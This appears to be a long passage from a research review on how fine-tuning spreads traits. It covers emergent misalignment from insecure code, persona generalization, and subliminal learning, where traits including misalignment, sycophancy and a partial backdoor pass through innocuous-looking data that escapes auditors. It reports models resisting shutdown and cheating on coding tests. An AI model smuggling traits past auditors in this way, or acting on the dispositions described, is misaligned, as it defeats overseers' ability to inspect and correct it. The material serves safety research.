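Here w(c) is the weight on each character. Suppose there are only two, a helpful one with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. The helpful character writes insecure code unasked 5% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the weights followed the ordinary rules of probability, each example of such code would multiply the odds of the malicious character by ten, because that character is ten times as likely to write it. The odds would be about even after two examples, and the malicious character would have about 91% of the weight after three.

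If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, say 90% of the time. Training on these examples therefore doesn't change the odds between the characters, and the model's behaviour on other tasks stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the bird names. A 19th-century writer is far more likely than a modern assistant to use Audubon's discarded names, so training on them shifts the odds toward the 19th-century writer.

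The formula only shows why one broad change can fit thousands of narrow examples at once. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, and a network holds no list of characters. Paulo and colleagues cite more direct support from earlier work, in which researchers found internal features linked to an "evil" persona. Strengthening these features raised misalignment, and weakening them lowered it but did not remove it completely. Paulo and colleagues also note that harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, so the cause is not simply that further training wears away a model's good behaviour.

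Li and colleagues argue that the account is too simple. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts and took the average. They then measured how far the activity on each of 822 new prompts was from that average, fine-tuned the model, and had another model score how "evil" its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got answers with higher evil scores. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. They report the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, which makes the relationship look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers.

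If the whole model had taken on a new character, its behaviour should not depend so much on distance. To check, the researchers instructed four of the original models to act evil and repeated the measurement on a broader set of prompts. The average correlation was −0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions, but results varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for an OLMo model, which was about the same as the OLMo model's correlation after fine-tuning. The contrast between instructed and fine-tuned models is clear in some cases and absent in at least one.

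A second test gives better evidence that bad medical advice and insecure code don't strengthen the same evil character in a model. Researchers can estimate a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with misaligned answers, and remove it while the model runs. In the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction estimated from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both datasets had strengthened the same character, removing the second direction should have worked at least roughly as well as removing the first.

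These results count against a single evil persona that switches on everywhere. They are consistent with the narrower version that Dubiński and colleagues favour, in which training strengthens a character mainly in conversations that resemble the training data. That would also explain why questions about a class or a Python string bring misalignment back. But this version makes weaker predictions, because it is still unclear which conversations count as similar.

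### Predicting how far a trait will spread

If a trait spreads in a regular way, a developer could estimate the damage in one area from measurements in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for such a pattern in five models from different families. They fine-tuned them on unsafe or flattering answers about one topic, such as medicine, and varied the training settings. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe or flattering answers on that topic and on others. The two rates roughly followed

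Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate on the training topic and p_out is the rate on another topic. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. The numbers α and β set the height and slope of the line.

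Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for some pair of topics. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would then give unsafe answers on the other topic about 31% of the time. If its medical rate were 84%, the predicted rate on the other topic would be about 54%.

Surprisingly, different models share nearly the same line. For each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all five models. In a harder test, where the line was fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. One OLMo model was a clear exception for one pair, with a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

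Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along its line, reducing the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

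The line is useful only to a developer who already knows which trait to measure and on which topics, and fitting it requires several fine-tuned models. It would not have helped anyone think of checking a bird-naming model for Victorian attitudes.

The system prompt used in training also affects how far a trait spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. They measured how closely each behaviour was tied to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so under almost every prompt, while models trained under some other prompts mostly did so only under those prompts.

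Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the assistant that a model plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour in other roles. On this account, the effects of training should spread widely if it alters the default persona, but stay close to the trained role if that role is far from the default. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the less widely the trained behaviour spread after fine-tuning, with average correlations of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other.

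They also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt just as it would under the default one. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the playful prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, a gap that vanished when the step was included. The gap fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The web text contained no cheating or flattery, so an auditor could approve both datasets and still miss how the first would change the effect of the second.

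### Whether a careful reader could have foreseen the effect

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether cases like the insecure code and the bird names are rare by building a system to search for more. The system produced 6,575 small datasets, each of which raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models they tried, although the effects were often modest and some did not reappear when they trained a model again.

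They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, but much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, while random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

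The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary training data. They do show that experts can read a dataset and still do little better than chance at picking the behaviour it causes, even from a list of eight options, which an auditor of a real dataset would not have.

These studies bear mostly on the claim that an auditor cannot trace a disposition to the training data, and they count against its strongest form. When Betley's team trained on secure code instead of insecure code, the misalignment did not appear. That traces the disposition to the insecure code, although finding which examples matter most takes further work. The studies provide much less evidence about recall, since a model might well be able to recite the old bird names. They also don't settle whether a model can report its new disposition, because most of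 them measured behaviour and did not ask the models to describe the change. An auditor with the data and the means to retrain could have found the source of both main effects, but probably would not have known from reading the data beforehand that there was anything to look for.

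## Fine-tuning on data that shows no sign of the trait

A security expert can see that insecure code is bad, and an ornithologist can recognise old bird names. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed even these clues in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They found that a model (the student) can pick up a trait of another model (the teacher) by training on data the teacher wrote, even when the data has no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

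### The experiment

The main version has five steps:

1. The experimenters give a model a system prompt that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
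5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the owl.

Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the main result for GPT-4.1. Student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time.

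The second student is an important control because fine-tuning on numbers can change a model's stated preferences regardless of the teacher's preference, so comparing a student only with the untrained model can mislead. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found such shifts after fine-tuning on data from teachers without a preference. The size of the shifts depended strongly on how likely the model was to name the animal before fine-tuning.

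The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. To test a more worrying trait, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned and gave harmful answers.

In another version, the misaligned teacher solved maths problems and wrote out its reasoning. The team kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. A student trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is the closest to real practice, where developers often use one model to write training data for another and filter out the bad examples.

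### Attempts to find the trait by reading

A filter that missed some signs of the trait could explain all these results, so Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data in three ways. They read many examples and saw no sign of it. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, but the models could not do so reliably. They put examples into a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and this did not reliably reveal the trait.

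Having people read the number lists is a weak test, since nobody knows how a love of owls would appear in digits. The failure of the prompt test is more informative, because fine-tuning on the same kind of data does change a model's behaviour. Similarly, GPT-3.5 located the unnamed cities better after fine-tuning than when it was given the distances in its prompt.

All three tests could still have missed something. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, later used an optimization method to work out from number lists which animal the teacher had been told to love. The lists therefore contain information about the trait that ordinary reading does not reveal.

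Some data in this line of research also turned out to show more sign of the trait than it first seemed to. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Fixed rules and a language model then remove answers that hint at the preference. The language model is told what to look for and instructed to flag even subtle signs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in follow-up work, people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers.

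*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations, so rewriting the data is not a dependable remedy. Freezing some of the model's layers during training helped only partly, and the model learned less of the intended task as more layers were frozen.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that lists of numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. This suggests that the lists contain patterns specific to one model rather than a meaning that any student could pick up. It also fits a theorem in their paper, which requires teacher and student to start from the same weights.

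GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, because they could pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think that OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives the condition for transfer as having "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

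Feng and colleagues later found some transfer of number-trained preferences even between different base models, but it was weak. Phantom transfer also works across models, which other researchers attribute to readable traces in its data. If a trait passes easily between unrelated models, an auditor therefore has some reason to recheck the text for such traces.

### LoRA rank and the amount of data

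In the original experiments on open models, Cloud and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with rank-8 LoRA adapters and found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues then varied the rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for owls and eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect rose and then fell as rank increased. Because of this pattern and because full fine-tuning failed to produce the effect, they concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA.

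Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on two choices in the experiment. One was the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same at every rank. With the usual scaling, low-rank adapters need a higher learning rate, so the shared rate left them undertrained. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the upside-down U disappeared. For all four animals they tried, including dolphins, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

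The effect also depended on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly, and the effect was almost equally strong at every rank tested. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones, so repetition did not make up for the smaller dataset.

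They explain both results by regularization, meaning any restriction that favours simple solutions over closely fitting each training example. A student can memorise 10,000 lists individually, but each added list makes this harder. A slight shift towards liking cats may be a simpler change that fits all of them a little better. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it passed one test. A rank-256 student barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists. With a penalty on large adapter weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without the penalty.

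The restrictions that Feng and colleagues tested encouraged hidden preferences instead of preventing them. Developers might expect such a penalty to prevent side effects, since it limits how far training can move the model. In earlier experiments, a different penalty, which kept the model's predictions close to those of the original, did keep misalignment from spreading to other subjects.

For each rank, they reported the percentage at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. The percentages therefore show how strong the effect can be, and a developer using ordinary settings may see a weaker one.

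Asking a model for its favourite animal can also miss the effect. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers, such as a short story. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of answer.

### The prompt can switch the preference on

Every Qwen2.5 conversation starts by default with a system prompt that tells the model it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher under this prompt, under a similar one naming ChatGPT, or under an empty one. They then tested each student under all three. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, the students did so at these rates:

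| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves almost every time under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen one. An auditor who tested it only with the default prompt would have concluded that it liked wolves less than the original model did. An auditor who used only an empty prompt would have missed most of the effect in the students trained under the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts. This dependence on the prompt resembles the conditional misalignment in models trained on insecure code, which also came back when the test resembled the training data.

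The exact wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt named Claude instead of Qwen in both training and testing, the rate reached 75.8% at the best rank. When the prompt was a paragraph of nonsense, the rate never rose much above the untrained model's.

Nief and colleagues tested where in a conversation the preference arises by applying the LoRA adapter to some tokens and not others. For students trained on cat and eagle lists under the Qwen prompt, most of the preference remained when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen". Very little remained when they switched it on everywhere except that word. The relevant changes were mostly in the early layers.

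They suggest that the name "Qwen" triggers the effect because the changed weights add a signal to the model's internal activity while it processes the name, and later tokens draw on that signal. In students trained with an empty system prompt, and so without the name, the effect came from the formatting markers that separate conversation turns. It disappeared when these markers were left out of training and testing.

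Nief and colleagues point out that different parts of the adapter may interfere with each other, so tokens other than the name might also have produced the preference. But the correction by Feng and colleagues does not count against the prompt having a role, because they tested their students under the same default prompt they had used in training.

### Making the effect appear where it had failed

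Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hu and colleagues saw very little in either of the two Llama models they trained, even after tuning the learning rate, but their optimization method could still recover the teacher's favourite animal from data those models had written. They concluded that the data carried the trait but the usual training method did not pass it to the student.

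They reasoned that the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, so the student should learn it more easily if training could imitate adding one. They tried appending 16 extra tokens, either random ones or emojis, to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. This gave training more places to store something like an instruction. They also tried training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into the numbers the rest of the network uses.

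Each change strengthened the effect and produced it in the Llama models. As a control for the second change, Hu and colleagues instead trained the unembedding matrix, which is the same size but turns the network's results back into tokens. This worked less well, so the number of trainable weights alone cannot explain the result.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) let a group of language models investigate subliminal learning without internet access. The agents proposed a new explanation for why traits sometimes fail to transfer and a method for restoring transfer.

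A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is harmless, because training on the same data in a different way might still produce the trait.

### What the student actually picks up

Counting how often a student names the teacher's favourite assumes that the student learns exactly that favourite. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, checked this by measuring many possible answers at once. They used 30 traits each for animals, colours and cities. For a teacher with trait z, they measured how much more likely the student became to give each answer z′:

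gain(z, z′) = average of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

The average covers ten questions about the student's preference. If training raises the chance of answering "green" from 2% to 6%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1.

A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of green, gained more. A rare answer can triple in probability and still be rare, but the pattern also held when answers were ranked by final probability.

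The gains clustered by similarity in every setting tested, including Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect by counting answers. A model's probabilities can therefore shift slightly even when its answers look unchanged. An investigator who suspects a particular trait should also test for similar ones.

A student may learn to mention something without learning whether the teacher liked it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved an animal or colour with teachers that hated it. Students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers chose 65% of the time and students of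 crimson-hating teachers 3%. At least for cats, the students mainly learned to bring up the animal rather than to love it.

The same experiments tested whether number lists can change how a model handles pictures. The students were versions of Qwen3-VL, which processes text and images, but they were trained only on text. Amjith and colleagues compared the students' internal activity for unrelated pictures, such as clouds, before and after training. For a cat student, a score of 100% would mean that this activity had shifted all the way from other animals to cats. The activity shifted towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 students. The average shift for animals and colours was only 5.44%, and it was 0.81% with a tenth of the training data.

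This small shift could still affect the output of another program. Qwen-Image, a picture generator, uses the same language model to interpret its prompts. When that model was replaced with a student of a teacher that favoured cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students of teachers that favoured colours or art styles changed the pictures by less than one percentage point, although their internal activity had shifted too. So a trait can be present in a model but show up in only some of its uses.

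Cloud and colleagues named the simplicity of traits such as favourite animals as a limitation of their study. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested harder traits. One student's score at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at the task. Another student partly acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. No student matched its teacher. On one task, imitating a randomly generated neural network, the effect was significant only when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written answers.

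### Judges that choose the data but do not write it

In all these cases the teacher writes the training data. Developers also use models as judges, which compare or score the student's own answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference without writing anything.

A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A copy of the same model acted as the judge and scored each list by

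Δs = log p(list | cat-loving prompt) − log p(list | neutral prompt)

A high score means a love of cats makes the list more probable. The experimenters labelled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

Compared with a control, the student's preference score for cats rose by 5.47. In a second student, trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, it fell by 7.87. The swap is the most convincing part of the study. Only the labels differed between the two students, so the labels must have carried the preference. The score rose by 6.52 in a student trained on lists that a cat-loving teacher had written.

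The judge determined which two of five lists to use in each example, as well as which of the two was preferred. There are 20 ways to pick a preferred and a rejected list from five, so each choice could carry up to 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per example, which is true only of the label. The effect was weak for pandas, and the main experiment needed the judge's exact probabilities, which a judge that only writes a verdict would not supply.

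Reinforcement learning can transmit traits in a similar way. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the first case with standard GRPO, using a language model as the judge.

Selection can even work on ordinary text from an existing dataset. Hu and colleagues scored 740,000 preference pairs by how much telling a model to be sycophantic, or overly agreeable, made it favour the preferred reply. They kept 25,000 of the highest-scoring pairs and trained five models on them. These models became more sycophantic than before, and more so than copies trained on randomly chosen pairs. Four of the five were unrelated to the scoring model, so this method does not depend on a shared base model, unlike training on number lists.

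Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They generated random numbers, estimated how training on each one would affect the model's favourite animal, and made the training software skip some of them. Skipping them changed which animal the model named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds, so no fixed code links certain numbers to certain animals.

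### How often ordinary training does this

Several groups have reproduced subliminal learning in a range of models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Researchers agree that the effect exists but still disagree about how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile because small changes to the prompt or training settings can remove it. Feng and colleagues reply that the apparent fragility may come from too little regularization. Low-rank adapters, weight penalties and large datasets are all common in practice, and each made the effect stronger in their experiments.

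The experiments still differ greatly from ordinary training in other ways. The standard system prompt tells the teacher that it thinks about its favourite animal all the time, and the student then trains on thousands of replies to nearly identical requests. Real datasets usually mix many tasks and sources, and few models have such a strong preference to pass on. But a company that trains a new model on its predecessor's output may well meet the condition of a shared base model.

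Evidence from ordinary training is only starting to appear. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy in OLMo-3, an open model, emerged during a standard stage of training on preference pairs. No experimenter had planted the trait, which makes this case more realistic than a love of owls.

An auditor cannot yet establish that a dataset is safe from the data alone. The same 25,800 number lists produced a strong preference for cats in one student model and almost none in another, so the auditor also needs to know which model the developer will train on them, and how.

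## How unrelated data can carry a trait: theory and mechanism

Ren's formula shows how a training step on one input can change a model's response to an unrelated one, since both pass through the same weights. It doesn't explain why the change should make a student resemble its teacher. Cloud and colleagues explained this for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. They proved that one small enough gradient step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any input, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

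### The theorem

Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher then learns a trait by taking one small gradient step. Its weights become θ₀ + d, where d lists the change in each weight. The student then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its own output and the teacher's on an unrelated input x.

Let J be a table of how fast each output on x changes as each weight changes. For small changes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. The student's step is therefore

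s ≈ η Jᵀ(Jd)

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, shows whether the step agrees with the teacher's change:

d · s ≈ η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. Since the step d lowered the loss on the trait, a student step that has a positive dot product with d also lowers that loss, whatever x is about.

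For example, suppose a model has only two weights and d = (3, 1). Its output on x rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second, so J = (1, −1). The teacher's output on x has risen by 3 − 1 = 2. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.2, −0.2). The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the dot product of the step with d is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so on balance the student has moved towards the teacher.

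The shared starting point matters because it makes J the same for both models. J turns the teacher's weight change into a difference in output, and Jᵀ turns that difference back into a weight change. If the student had started from other weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and much of the gap between the models' outputs would be unrelated to the trait. The result would no longer be a square, so it could be negative.

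The guarantee is weak in that it allows the student to learn nothing from an input x. This happens when the teacher's change does not affect its output on x, so Jd is zero.

### A classifier that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

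The student never saw a digit or a label during training, yet it classified 55.28% of real test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested which conditions matter. In their version, the student's accuracy was 75.16% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% when it did not. Accuracy also stayed at chance when they froze the layers that feed both sets of outputs and trained only the extra outputs. The student's ability to read digits therefore came from changes to those layers.

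Noise worked better as training input than real images of digits. Li and colleagues argue that random inputs exercise more of the network, so Jd is less likely to be close to zero. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5. A student gave the cat as its answer 90.8% of the time after training on a cat-loving teacher's number lists, 63.1% after training on the teacher's continuations of gibberish, and 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions.

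### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only one small step, but real training takes thousands. After the first step, the student no longer has the shared weights, so later steps could in principle undo the progress. Kitkana and Arora tested this in the digit classifier by comparing the student's actual gradient at each step with the gradient that would have taught it digits directly. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.0075.

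To test whether this slight agreement mattered, they removed from each step the part that agreed with the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. So the student learned digits from the slight agreement. This method would be hard to use as a defence, because computing the digit gradient requires labelled digits, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to worry about couldn't compute the equivalent gradient. A more practical remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model early in training, lowered accuracy only to 48.97%.

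A more basic gap for language models is that the theorem assumes the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt. For this case, Hu and colleagues proved that, on average, no system prompt makes the teacher's replies more probable than the prompt that produced them. In principle, enough number lists would therefore identify the prompt. But the proof assumes unlimited and unfiltered data, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning the weights will find what the prompt contained.

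A trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small Pythia models, whose developers had released versions trained under different conditions. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

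The theorem therefore describes a condition that favours transfer, and something else must allow the weaker transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues also found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up at different times in pretraining, which the theorem does not predict.

### Which tokens carry the signal

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that particular numbers are tied to particular animals inside a model. A language model computes the probability of each token by comparing its internal activity with a vector for that token. It has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in which to place their vectors, so the vectors of some unrelated tokens must overlap. Zur and colleagues called such pairs entangled tokens. If "owl" and "087" were entangled, making the teacher more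 likely to say "owl" would also make it slightly more likely to write "087". A student trained on the teacher's numbers would learn to favour "087", which would also raise its probability of saying "owl".

They tested this without any fine-tuning. Telling Qwen2.5 that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, and subliminal learning also worked for many of those 12. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in others.

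But a number in the prompt passes through the whole network, so this test does not show that overlapping output vectors cause the effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that Qwen splits a number into several tokens, which complicates any explanation based on single tokens. When Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, subliminal learning of owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28% but did not disappear.

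Simon Schrodi and colleagues then tested the explanation more directly by training students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. The preference still transferred, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi's team traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. For example, if a cat-loving teacher continues a list with 5 where an owl-loving one would have written 7, the 5 is evidence of which teacher wrote the list. Divergence tokens are a small share of the data, but according to Nief and colleagues, the effect vanished when Schrodi's team excluded them from training.

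Nief and colleagues also found that the preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. Entangled tokens written by chance cannot explain the transfer in that case, because the teacher never picked tokens at random.

Individual numbers may still matter in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the data with a random one, keeping only the frequency with which the teacher began its lists with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers in the data removed most of the effect. The share of the signal that lies in the choice of numbers rather than their order therefore seems to depend on the model.

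### The steering-vector account

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why imitating a 5 instead of a 7 should make a model love cats. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors. At each layer, a model represents the token it is processing as a list of a few thousand numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that an experimenter adds to these numbers to shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats.

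They propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself. They define two vectors, each an average over many number-list requests x:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is the internal activity of the original model and h′ that of the student. So v_teacher is the shift that the cat prompt causes, and v_student is the shift that fine-tuning causes. The cosine similarity between the two measures how far the student has copied the teacher's shift:

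cos(v_teacher, v_student) = (v_teacher · v_student) / (‖v_teacher‖ ‖v_student‖)

This rose steadily during the first 1,000 training steps for every trait tested. In students whose teachers had no trait, it stayed at about 0.1.

Two vectors can be similar without causing the preference, so Blank and colleagues added and removed them in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. They first changed how the teacher wrote its data:

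- With the cat prompt in place but v_teacher removed from the teacher's activity, the number lists passed on almost none of the preference.
- With no cat prompt but v_teacher added, the lists did pass it on.

They then did the same with finished models. Adding v_student to the original model made it favour the animal without fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activity along v_student to the original model's level removed over half of the preference. The rest is unexplained, and in Qwen, adding the vector did not fully recreate the preference for cats either.

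On this account, the same vector makes the model talk about cats when the subject is animals and slightly changes which digits it writes when the subject is numbers. The filter removes every mention of cats but leaves the changes in the digits. A student can imitate those changes by learning the vector, which also makes the student talk about cats when the subject is animals.

The same process occurs with vectors that have no meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, students trained on the teachers' number lists learned those vectors but acquired no recognisable trait.

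### Which traits transfer, and to which models

If the account is right, a trait should transfer only if its vector can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5 by adding each animal's v_teacher to the original model and separately training a student on that animal's number lists. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.752. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector did not steer the model at all, and the student did not learn the preference. The peacock vector worked well, but the student had learned nothing after two passes over the data and had learned the preference after ten.

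The correlation may arise simply because teachers with strong preferences both produce effective vectors and pass on more of the preference. Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly each teacher favoured its animal. The Pythia teachers acquired their preference through fine-tuning instead of a prompt, so the result may not apply directly to Qwen.

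The account also offers a reason why number lists usually fail to affect a different base model. Two models may both have a direction for cats, but it need not alter their digits in the same way. To check this, Blank and colleagues measured how much a vector helped a model predict text:

relative improvement = (loss without vector − loss with vector) / loss without vector

Steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict number lists that the same model wrote when prompted to show the trait. But steering OLMo 3 with its own trait vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists for the same trait. If models share a little of this side effect, that could explain the weak transfer Tang and colleagues found between unrelated models.

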